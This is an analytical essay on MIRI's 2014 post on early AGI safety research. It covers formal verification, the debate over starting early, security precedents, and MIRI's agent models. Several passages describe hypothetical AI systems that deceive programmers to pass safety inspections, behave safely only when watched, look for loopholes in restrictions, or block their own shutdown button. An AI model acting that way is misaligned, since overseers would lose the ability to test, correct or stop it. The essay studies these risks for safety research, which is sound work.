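# "Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering": MIRI's 2014 case for starting safety research early

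## The post, its author and its setting at MIRI

"Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering" is an essay on how to start making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe long before anyone can build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on its blog on 4 August 2014. Its author, Rob Bensinger, accepted that AGI appeared to be decades away but argued that safety research could usefully begin anyway. He sorted the early work into two kinds. *Verification-directed* research improves the tools engineers use to check that a complex system does what its designers specified. *Requirements-directed* research investigates what people should want from an AGI, and involves building small mathematical models of agents that have the desired properties. Bensinger wrote that researchers "can probably make progress" in both kinds of work well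 before a working AGI exists, and that nobody should rule that out before trying some basic research.

MIRI's site and LessWrong, the discussion forum where a copy appeared on 6 August, both list Bensinger as the post's author. The post draws on several pieces by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, but he did not write it. Bensinger thanks him for feedback and cites him in the third person.

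Bensinger joined the institute in 2013, according to MIRI's staff page *Rob Bensinger*. In a staff announcement of March 2014, MIRI (2014) described his part-time job as explaining open problems with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. His project at the time was naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. He therefore wrote the post as an explainer, and its lists of promising projects draw mostly on other people's research.

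### AGI, verification and proof

Bensinger defines an AGI as a machine that can adapt to a very wide range of situations to achieve its goals consistently. He compares it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue played well from any board position, and an AGI would act just as effectively in any physical or computational environment it met. The definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to think as people do. An AGI's breadth creates problems for engineers because its owners would have reasons to use it in more and more settings, which makes it hard to build a realistic test environment or to write down in advance everything the machine must do.

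Engineers already have a discipline for safety-critical systems, such as flight control, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and then carry out two separate checks, verification and validation (V&V). David Cook, who had worked on the simulations for the US military's Airborne Laser, gave Muehlhauser the standard formulas in MIRI's interview *David Cook on the VV&A process*. Verification means asking "are we building the system right?" and validation means asking "are we building the right system?"

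A lift controller might be required never to move the lift with its doors open. Verification checks that the controller meets this requirement, while validation checks that the requirement captures what passengers need. This requirement is not enough, because a lift that never moves would meet it.

The obvious way to verify the controller is to try it out. If it tracks 30 on/off variables, such as which buttons are lit, whether the motor is running and whether the doors are shut, these can combine in 2^30 ways, or 1,073,741,824. Testing a thousand combinations a second would take about twelve and a half days, which is feasible. With 60 variables, it would take more than 36 million years. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion, and Bensinger gives it as one reason why the AI software of 2014 was already hard to check. Software that learns is even harder to check, because it can change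 after testing. He quotes a 2012 paper on Air Force flight-critical systems by Hinchman and colleagues, who concluded that full testing of autonomous systems was becoming impossible, so engineers could report only that a system appeared to be safe after a given amount of testing.

Formal methods can avoid the need to check a billion combinations one by one. They are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them, often with a computer checking the proof. In the lift example, the controller could follow two rules: start the motor only if the doors are shut, and open the doors only if the motor is off. The lift begins parked with its doors shut, so the requirement holds at the start. If it holds at some later moment, the next action could break it only by starting the motor while the doors are open, or by opening the doors while the motor is running, and the rules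 forbid both. So the requirement still holds after that action, and by the same reasoning after every later one, whatever the values of the other 28 variables.

Writing the proof also shows that the argument assumes the controller does one thing at a time. If it can start the motor and open the doors in the same instant, a parked lift with shut doors meets the conditions of both rules, and it sets off with its doors opening. A tester who presses one button at a time might never see this happen, but anyone who tries to prove the requirement finds the problem almost immediately.

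What a proof leaves open is the subject of a post that Muehlhauser wrote in October 2013, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). The specification may omit something that matters, and the proof itself may contain a mistake. His cases come from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Before long Ron Rivest pointed out that the job became much easier for an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which Rabin's formal requirements had not allowed for. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a security proof, and two years later other cryptographers broke it. The four-page proof of one theorem had contained an error that nobody had noticed. (The lift has its own version of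 Rabin's problem. The proof concerns a variable labelled "doors shut", and a jammed sensor can set that variable wrongly.)

Bensinger adopted this caution, writing that formal proofs about an AGI would count only as "especially strong probabilistic evidence". He did not adopt the slogan in the same piece by Muehlhauser, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The cryptographic cases don't support the slogan, since they show proofs failing and provide no evidence about how systems without proofs turn out. Muehlhauser was more moderate in a footnote, where he wrote that he did not expect anyone to verify an entire AGI and suggested that proofs might cover only the top layer of control.

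By then formal verification had a respectable record on smaller systems. Muehlhauser listed flight control software, rail control, pacemakers, compilers, operating system kernels and computer chips, where interest grew after a division error in its processors cost Intel $500 million. But formal verification usually covered only part of a system. Only about a tenth of CICS, an IBM transaction-processing system often cited as a major application, went through formal techniques. Cook, who had worked in software for over 40 years, told Muehlhauser that he had never worked on a project that used formal V&V. He had taught the basics and found them very time-consuming.

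### Muehlhauser's interviews and essays

MIRI was a small organisation when the post appeared. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, had four by the following March, and raised $1,237,557 in contributions during the year. Its core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a research field for the technical problem of getting good outcomes from highly capable AI. No established field of that kind existed, so Muehlhauser asked people in neighbouring fields how they worked.

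Muehlhauser published 16 expert interviews in the second half of 2013 and 54 in 2014. Their topics ranged from genomics to chip design, but safety and security engineering came up repeatedly. In March 2014, Muehlhauser (2014) announced nine new interviews in *Research Updates*, including Bob Constable on writing programs that are correct by construction, Armando Tacchella on safety in future AI systems, and John Ridgway on safety-critical systems. Bensinger's post cites two others, with the verification researcher Gerwin Klein and the computer security pioneer Roger Schell.

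Interviews appealed to MIRI partly because they took little staff time. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser estimated that an interview took a few hours, while even a short analysis post took 5 to 25. He also wanted to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree, but he judged that the year's efforts of this sort had only "weakly confirmed" some assumptions or taken small steps toward a better test. His example of confirmation was Greg Morrisett, an expert on secure and reliable software, who said that he completely agreed with the post on mathematical proofs. Few specialists would dispute what that post said about proofs and software, and Morrisett's agreement hardly bears on whether anyone can prepare for AGI decades ahead. In mid-2014 MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority because of apparent diminishing returns.

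Two essays by Muehlhauser from 2013 are closer to the argument of Bensinger's post. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published in August, sets out a common view among engineers and then raises doubts about it. Engineers commonly hold that black-box testing (giving a system inputs and observing its outputs) provides some confidence, and that people have further ways of checking a system if they can see why it behaves as it does. Unfortunately, the methods that perform best are often the hardest to understand. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them about why the network gave a particular answer. In a logic-based program, people write the knowledge down as statements with exact meanings, which they can inspect and sometimes prove things about, but such programs had far fewer uses. Muehlhauser concluded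 that funders and researchers could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent.

He also has doubts about this view. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he asks whether that is still true at 100,000 of each. He also asks how much of the apparent transparency comes from a good user interface. If transparency fades with size, choosing logic helps little in the large systems where people would most want transparency.

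Bensinger does not list this essay among his references, but its concerns appear throughout his post. He warns that safety engineering will become much harder if AI algorithms grow more opaque, and his list of verification projects opens with tools for inspecting AI systems. There he complains that programmers adopt techniques such as boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, because they work on some problems, before anyone understands when and why they work. He suggests computational learning theory, which can be used to prove limits on how badly a learning algorithm will do, as one remedy. He leaves out the essay's advice to favour transparent kinds of AI over opaque ones, so his programme does not depend on persuading AI developers to give up the methods that perform best.

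The November essay, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, is shorter and does appear in his references. It describes how philosophers argued for centuries over how anyone can learn what causes what, with some holding that only experiments could settle it. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from a data set in seconds. Muehlhauser thought the problems of "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for a powerful AI that stays beneficial, were following the same path. They had begun as vague wishes, such as wanting the machine to remain benevolent while it rewrites its own algorithms. Researchers had since turned toy versions of a few of these problems into mathematics.

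Muehlhauser thought people were much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of learning from experience. Muehlhauser argued that it does not quite solve it, for subtle reasons he left for Yudkowsky to explain later, and that a similar mistake in the first self-improving AGI could be fatal.

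Bensinger used this essay to justify MIRI's choice of work. He wrote that AGI safety was just beginning to enter the mathematics stage, so MIRI built simplified models of agents and derived their properties, and left the extension of existing verification tools largely to others. The causation story is limited evidence because it is a single, successful case. Muehlhauser does not count the philosophical questions that never became mathematics, or the inventions that engineers made before theorists could explain them, such as the steam engine, which came well before thermodynamics. Bensinger makes the safer claim that engineering innovations "often" begin in earlier mathematics, which is enough if the aim is only to show that early theory is worth trying.

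### Reception

Bensinger presented the LessWrong copy as "a very basic introduction to AGI safety work" and told regular readers that probably only the discussion of verification and validation would be new to them. The response was mild, which was normal for MIRI's technical writing. A 2025 copy of the LessWrong archive shows 24 points, the forum's tally of readers' votes, and 8 comments, several of them arguing about how much certainty formal proofs can give. A post from the same week by the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, on decision-making under uncertainty, has the same two figures. The most popular post of those days, about agency and role-playing, has 242 points.

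The post has few later citations. Muehlhauser's review of 2014 only lists it in a footnote, as one of 15 strategic analyses from that year. His own November 2013 essay, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, did only somewhat better. It had about 3,500 unique page views after some three months, and its LessWrong copy shows five later links to it over more than twelve years, four of them in comments. Bensinger's post matters because it clearly states how MIRI framed the problem in 2014, not because it was influential. It may have been cited so little partly because MIRI released an overview of its technical research agenda before the end of that year. MIRI wrote the overview to bring newcomers into the field, and a researcher who wanted something to cite would more naturally have chosen it.

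## Whether to start decades ahead or wait

### Bensinger's argument for urgency

In his post for MIRI, Bensinger addresses two doubts about starting early: whether AGI in particular deserves concern, and whether useful work is possible so far ahead. He answers the first with a reason drawn from each word in the name. An AGI will be intelligent, so it will tend to be complex, adaptive and autonomous, which makes exhaustive testing hopeless. It will be general, so no test environment or specification will cover all its uses. It will be artificial, so its designers cannot rely on the intuitions that help them predict other people.

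Bensinger's evidence on testing comes from machines much simpler than AGI, such as Mars rovers, which nobody can pilot directly from Earth. He quotes a paper by Hinchman and colleagues on the limits of testing. That paper cites a 2010 Air Force report, which concluded that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking. Bensinger thought that safety research on autonomous systems was improving but still lagged behind work on what the systems could do. He thought people should worry now unless they had a reason to expect that high assurance would become easy on the way to AGI, or that AGI was unlikely.

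The Air Force example supports him only in part. Engineers could not check the more autonomous aircraft, so the aircraft did not get certified. This held back deployment, which is what a cautious person would want. Being unable to check a system becomes dangerous if developers can deploy it anyway.

AGI also adds a hazard that ordinary software does not have. An AGI gets things done by modelling its environment, which includes its programmers. Their beliefs about the program affect whether they let it run, change it or shut it down. A program that searches for actions that serve its goal may therefore find that passing a safety inspection serves it, and choose actions that make it look safer than it is. This requires no human motive, and Bensinger calls an AGI "deceptive" simply if its planning algorithm identifies some human misconception as useful for its goals. The hazard undermines testing.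 A lift controller works the same way whether or not an inspector is in the lift, so each successful trip is some evidence about the next one. If a system can tell an inspection from ordinary use, a hundred successful inspections may show only that it behaves safely when inspected.

Bensinger then rejects three easy ways out:

- Developers might trust intelligence to bring good goals with it. J. Storrs Hall had conjectured this in 2007, on the grounds that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. Bensinger answers with an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who saw no particular reason for AIs to converge on human values such as compassion. A superintelligent machine could have no goal except to make paperclips.
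- Programmers might write the rules in by hand, for example by turning "don't deceive" into "don't communicate information you believe to be false". That version permits lies of omission and misleadingly literal answers. A child picks up the rest without being told, but a program has only the rule. Even if it later understands what the programmers meant, it may go on pursuing what they wrote.
- Developers might train the system on outcomes that people approve of, such as camera images of smiling humans. A powerful search can find ways of producing those images that would never occur to a child, and good behaviour while the system is weak may say little about its behaviour once it is stronger.

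These arguments show that each method could fail, but not how likely each is to fail. Bensinger calls them quick examples and adds that the biggest risks may come from problems so counterintuitive that programmers never think of them. That is a reason for humility about testing, but it also counts against his own proposal, because researchers can hardly prepare for problems they haven't thought of.

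### The case for waiting

Someone can accept that AGI will be dangerous and still want to wait, because nobody yet knows how an AGI will work. Later researchers will know more about that and will have better tools and real systems to study. Money and talent used now won't be available then, and much of the early work may turn out to address the wrong problems.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a version of this argument on 3 July 2014, a month before Bensinger's post. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which covers threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, he calls the difficulty nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the most critical risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord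 thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

A few even chances are enough to produce a figure like that. Suppose a project has a one-in-two chance of meeting each of four conditions: it addresses the right risk, it takes a useful approach, nobody else would have done the work, and later tools won't make the work trivial. If these chances are independent, the project's expected value is one-sixteenth of what it would be if all four conditions were known to hold.

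Ord still wanted people to start early on some work, such as choosing a direction, training, and building a movement. He thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also allowed for serial depth, where one stage of research has to finish before the next can begin. If safety needed ten results in sequence and each took two years, a crash programme in the last five years would fail however many people it hired. But Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of had a time scale of a couple of years at most. In a survey of 174 experts that he cites, the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years left, he suggested moving gradually from movement building to specialist technical work.

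His caveats are more favorable to MIRI than his "tenth" is. Early technical work can show whether a risk is credible and give a subject the academic standing to attract other researchers. Bensinger's reasons for MIRI's mathematical work were partly similar. He expected it to improve the choice of research priorities, and he wanted to start a subfield that had no clear set of open problems, publication venues or supervisors. If attracting researchers is the main justification, though, they matter more than the early theorems, and a critic could reasonably ask whether mathematics was the best way to attract them.

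The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical than Ord. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said he had not heard a compelling reason to spend resources on AI risk now instead of later. He expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He also thought that people who usefully anticipate problems generally work from concrete designs, not abstract descriptions of systems, which counts directly against MIRI's approach. He thought AI was at least a century away and that even field-building was premature.

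For Hanson, the case for starting early depends a lot on how suddenly AI arrives. He had written that "foom", a scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes over the world, was still the main reason for society to be concerned now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies to him with several others. He returned to the question in 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he asked why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI progress is not unusually "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few big jumps.

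Bensinger's post does not rely on foom, and the hazard it describes is a partial answer to Hanson. An AI that manipulates its programmers' beliefs would hide the signs he expects them to see. Hanson could reasonably reply that, under gradual progress, the first systems to try this would probably do it badly, so researchers could catch them and learn from them. The disagreement is then about whether clumsy deception comes long enough before competent deception for researchers to do so.

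Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the case for waiting in a 2015 interview. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). In the longer quotation in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he grants that overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but says "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he adds that people have not even landed on Mars yet.

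The comparison to overpopulation on Mars depends largely on the timescale. Ng thought human-level AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, while Bensinger was writing about decades. The comparison also depends on the problem developing slowly. Mars would fill up visibly over generations, and settlers would be there to deal with it, whereas the hazard Bensinger describes could arrive with the first system able to model its programmers well.

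Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, had a more practical reason for waiting. In 2016 he surveyed AI researchers and argued that the results refuted Bostrom's figures on when human-level AI would come. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential. In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections, Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He expected ample time to design off-switches after one of these signs appeared. This plan is better than simply waiting because it includes a signal to start work. But it works only if the time left after the signal is longer than the research takes, and Etzioni could not know either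 length.

### MIRI's replies

Later in 2014, Nate Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein published MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which includes a short section called "Why Start Now?". They concede that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but reply that failing to prepare at all "poses substantially larger risks", though they estimate neither risk. Their reply also does not address Ord's argument, which compares early research with later research rather than with no research.

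Elsewhere in their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein give better reasons not to wait. Because they didn't know what architecture advanced AI would have, they chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to raise, whether it came in ten years or a hundred. They also considered whether later researchers could hand the work to AI systems. For some problems this would be unsafe, because an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for designing an AI without such incentives. They also didn't expect ordinary progress to supply the missing theory in time. Developers might build a very capable system using methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that anyone could then make it safe.

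In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni issued a "call to arms" to computer scientists, predicting that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein end their section with the opposite worry, that society might fail to reject unsafe agents. This worry applies most where there is nothing like the Air Force's certification process, which kept hard-to-check aircraft out of service.

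When Soares announced the agenda on LessWrong, a reader objected that safety and capability had to develop together and that even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but nobody had one, it might be some time before anyone did, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety until then. He compared the situation to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but Shannon had shown what a practical program needed to approximate.

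Another commenter pointed to bridges and aircraft, where engineers needed experiments alongside theory because real materials and airflow were too complicated to work out from first principles. Soares agreed that practical work was also necessary, but doubted that experiments on the systems of 2014 would be relevant, since those systems were too far from AGI. This applies Ord's point about nearsightedness to experiments but not to theory. Soares could exempt theory only if its problems would carry over to whatever people eventually built. Shannon had less reason to worry, because the rules of chess define checkmate exactly and were not going to change.

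### Precedents in security and cryptography

Bensinger's case for trying also rests on fields where people prepared early. He mentions climate change and asteroids in passing but relies more on computer security. He writes that researchers successfully studied covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking data, decades before anyone saw them in use, and that Roger Schell had cited a few other successes. To use a covert channel, a program that can read secret files but cannot send messages might keep the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and leave it idle for a second to signal a 0. A second program on the same machine, with no access to the files, could then read the secret bit by bit by timing its own work. In 1973, Butler Lampson called the general difficulty of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem".

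Schell's account, in MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, is much less encouraging. He gave a "definite yes" when Muehlhauser asked whether people had begun research a decade or two ahead of a challenge, and he dated the start even earlier than Lampson did, to official reports of 1970 and 1972. But he did not expect to find many examples, and said the few he knew were "not particularly notable" for applying significant results when the challenge arrived. One was Multics, an operating system whose developers made security central to the idea of a shared "computing utility". The industry took up the same idea decades later as cloud computing, but in his view without paying significant attention to security. Intel built Multics-like protections into its chips, but hardly any operating system used them. In 2001 Schell listed the field's remaining hard problems, with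 covert channels appearing twice, and he still thought the list was reasonable when Muehlhauser interviewed him.

Schell also says the early research began because, in the late 1960s, breaking into military systems and patching the holes had failed to make them secure. The researchers therefore had real machines with a known weakness, which is closer to Hanson's idea of useful early work than to MIRI's.

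The claim about decades of advance notice is also doubtful. Jonathan Millen, an early researcher on covert channels, told Muehlhauser in an interview for MIRI that nobody may ever know when real attacks began. The stolen data stays in place, so the victim may notice nothing, and a victim who does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Millen's only evidence of attacks before 1999 was a remark by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, who told a workshop that there had been some but would say no more. The absence of public reports is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the researchers were.

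Millen gave a better-documented case, in which early knowledge did not help much. Researchers knew by 1985 that an attacker could hijack an internet connection by exploiting the numbers that keep its data in order. Kevin Mitnick did so in 1995, and recommendations for the standards followed in 1996. When Millen spoke, a widespread solution had only recently come within reach. Millen still favoured decades of support for general-purpose tools such as program verifiers, which people can apply to new problems as they appear. Ord favours flexible resources for the same reason.

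Post-quantum cryptography is a stronger precedent, and it has become stronger since 2014. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers efficiently, which would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. No such computer existed, but cryptographers worked on replacements anyway. The US standards agency NIST called for candidates in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result. At least one security problem has therefore had a much longer lead time than Ord's business examples.

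NIST's post-quantum standards have turned out to be useful against a threat their designers were not preparing for. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the NIST standards, which rest on different mathematics. Without the earlier work, there would be no finished standards to move to. Still, adoption had been slow, much as in Schell's examples. The two companies had planned to take several more years to finish moving their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

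Early replacements can have flaws of their own. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's separate work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the NIST standards, produced a new quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against those standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. The CIRG cryptographers expect improvements to the attack and recommend systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another. Otto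 (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability to switch as the real measure of readiness.

AGI safety in 2014 resembled post-quantum cryptography in that the dangerous machine did not yet exist and a late start might leave too little time. Cryptographers had an extra reason to hurry, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once a capable quantum computer exists. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already doing this.

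The larger difference is that cryptographers could state the threat exactly in advance, because Shor's algorithm showed which systems would fail and why. They could specify what an attacker with a quantum computer could do, propose a replacement, and spend years trying to break it on paper and on ordinary computers. In 2014, AGI researchers had no equivalent description of the machine and no agreed definition of a safe one. MIRI was therefore at an earlier stage than cryptographers had reached in 1994. Bensinger hoped that requirements-directed research would begin to supply the missing description and definition.

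## What to work on: models of agents, verification or experiments

MIRI put most of its effort into requirements-directed research, building mathematical models of agents. Bensinger also wanted engineers to extend the verification tools they already used on real software. Several of MIRI's critics thought researchers would learn more from existing AI systems or from simpler forerunners of AGI.

### MIRI's models of agents

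MIRI's post lists four requirements-directed projects, in which researchers build toy models of agents and look for places where the models fail:

- Guarantee that an agent stays stable as it modifies itself. People might accept an occasional mistake in its speech software, but they would want strong assurance about the part that approves changes.
- Specify checks on its behaviour, such as limiting it to answering questions or installing tripwires. An agent that doesn't help to regulate itself may look for loopholes in its restrictions.
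- Find methods by which an agent can improve its model of what its users want, instead of relying on goals written by hand.
- Work out ideal standards for prediction, decision-making and cooperation, as a foundation for practical designs.

The project on self-modification shows best how this research works, because the toy models soon ran into a theorem of logic.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent may take an action only after proving that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering building a smarter successor that will also act only after proving in T that its actions are safe. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.

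It can't do this by checking the successor's actions one at a time. If it could work them all out in advance, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. It needs a general argument, and the obvious one has two steps:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Step 1 follows from the successor's program. Step 2 looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. For any statement P:

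*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

To apply step 2 to opening the floodgates, T must prove "if T proves that opening the floodgates is safe, then opening them is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves that opening the floodgates is safe. So if T proved step 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the general lesson that a proof system can't prove that its proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove that statement.

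The agent can get round the problem by using a stronger system than its successor does. Let T1 be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T1 can take step 2 for a successor that uses plain T, but that successor cannot approve another agent that uses T. Starting with a stronger system only delays the difficulty. If T10 is the result of adding ten such axioms in turn, an agent with T10 can approve a successor with T9, which can approve one with T8, and so on. Each agent therefore has a weaker logic than the one before, although it is supposed to be smarter. The tenth successor is back at plain T and cannot approve a successor of its own in this way.

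*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another way to avoid the obstacle, which is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Both versions give up some of the freedom that made self-improvement attractive.

An agent can also rely on its successors too readily. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task because it can prove that a later version of itself will do it. Every later version reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

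Real AI systems may never face either problem, because they don't act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would have to reason with uncertainty, but reported that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds one such obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two logics that avoid it. The difficulty is therefore not limited to MIRI's toy model, but these results don't show that a trained neural network would face it.

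In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's plans with three critics, and the transcript appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might never arise in real AI, or might have a very simple solution. MIRI valued it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on and offered a way to begin studying the larger subject of how a machine reasons about itself. Choosing a problem for these reasons is a sensible way to start a field, but it means that solving the obstacle would be weak evidence of progress toward a safe AGI.

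### MIRI's reasons and its technical agenda

Bensinger wanted to open up an uncrowded field and improve the choice of research priorities, and he also expected abstract models to apply to many kinds of software. Muehlhauser adds more practical reasons in the Open Philanthropy transcript. He found that technical research attracted very able people and the attention of academics more easily than strategy work did. He also thought that only people trying to design an AGI would answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder a safe AGI is to build than an unsafe one.

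The technical agenda of late 2014 turned the post's four projects into six topics. Self-modification became "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. The project on ideal standards split into three topics:

- Realistic world-models, which covers Bensinger's own subject of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.
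- Decision theory. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the two are bound to make the same move.
- Logical uncertainty. Someone can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the chute.

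The project on learning what users want became "value specification" and kept much the same aim. The project on checks changed the most. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone could reliably restrict what a superintelligent system does, so they looked for agents with no incentive to escape or deceive. Although they considered program verification crucial, they left it out, mainly because a "vibrant community" was already studying it.

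An exchange in the Open Philanthropy transcript shows why incentives are hard to specify. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that pursues a goal but doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested one that achieves as much as it can on condition that it always shuts down when the signal arrives. Yudkowsky replied that this agent would put its hand over the button, so that the signal never arrived and the condition was never broken. Like the lift that never moves, the agent would meet the requirement but be useless to the people who wrote it. Steinhardt agreed, but thought researchers should solve several other problems first. A year later the agenda listed the shutdown problem as open, with one partial solution.

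### Verification and the seL4 microkernel

Two of the five verification-directed projects in MIRI's post are to design hardware and software from the start to be formally verifiable, and to create more verified libraries and compilers. Bensinger wanted the libraries to target newer programming tools, though this would do less for systems already in wide use. Another project would produce tools for inspecting AI systems.

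The other two projects would extend proof techniques. One would develop the methods engineers need to recheck a program each time it adapts. The other would explore whether they could reuse more proofs with homotopy type theory, a new foundation for mathematics that treats equivalent structures as identical. For example, one program might store dates as day and month, and another as month and day. The formats carry the same information, so suitable software could automatically convert a proof about one program into a proof about the other.

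The model for much of this was seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a microkernel contains only the parts that need privileged access to the hardware. Gerwin Klein, who led the project that produced a machine-checked proof of seL4 in 2009, described it to Muehlhauser in an interview for MIRI. Linux has a few million lines of code, while seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Device drivers, graphics, file systems and network software all run outside it.

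Klein's team designed the kernel for proof from the beginning. He thought that verifying finished code not designed for proof would take much more effort, and that engineers might be unable to fix a serious fault found so late. The team first proved that the C code correctly implements a simpler, more abstract description of the kernel. Years later they used that description to prove that the kernel protects data from unauthorised changes. They didn't have to look at the C code again, because any property of this kind that holds for the description also holds for the code. The second proof took a twentieth of the effort of the first.

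A verified kernel also makes larger systems easier to check, because it can isolate their components. Klein's example is a device that must protect its log file. Proving that no component with disk access ever overwrites the log may be infeasible. Engineers could instead put a small filter in front of the file system that blocks any write to the log, and verify only the filter. This works if the kernel guarantees that nothing can bypass the filter.

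The simplex architecture uses the same idea for autonomous vehicles. A complex controller flies a drone while a much simpler one, which engineers can verify, checks whether the drone stays within safe limits. If the complex controller fails or an attacker takes it over, the simple one takes control and flies the drone home or lands it in a free spot. Klein called this a good first step that doesn't work for everything. The architecture needs a simple test for danger and a safe state to return to. A drone's height and speed provide a test, but an AGI that was misleading its programmers could keep every reading within limits.

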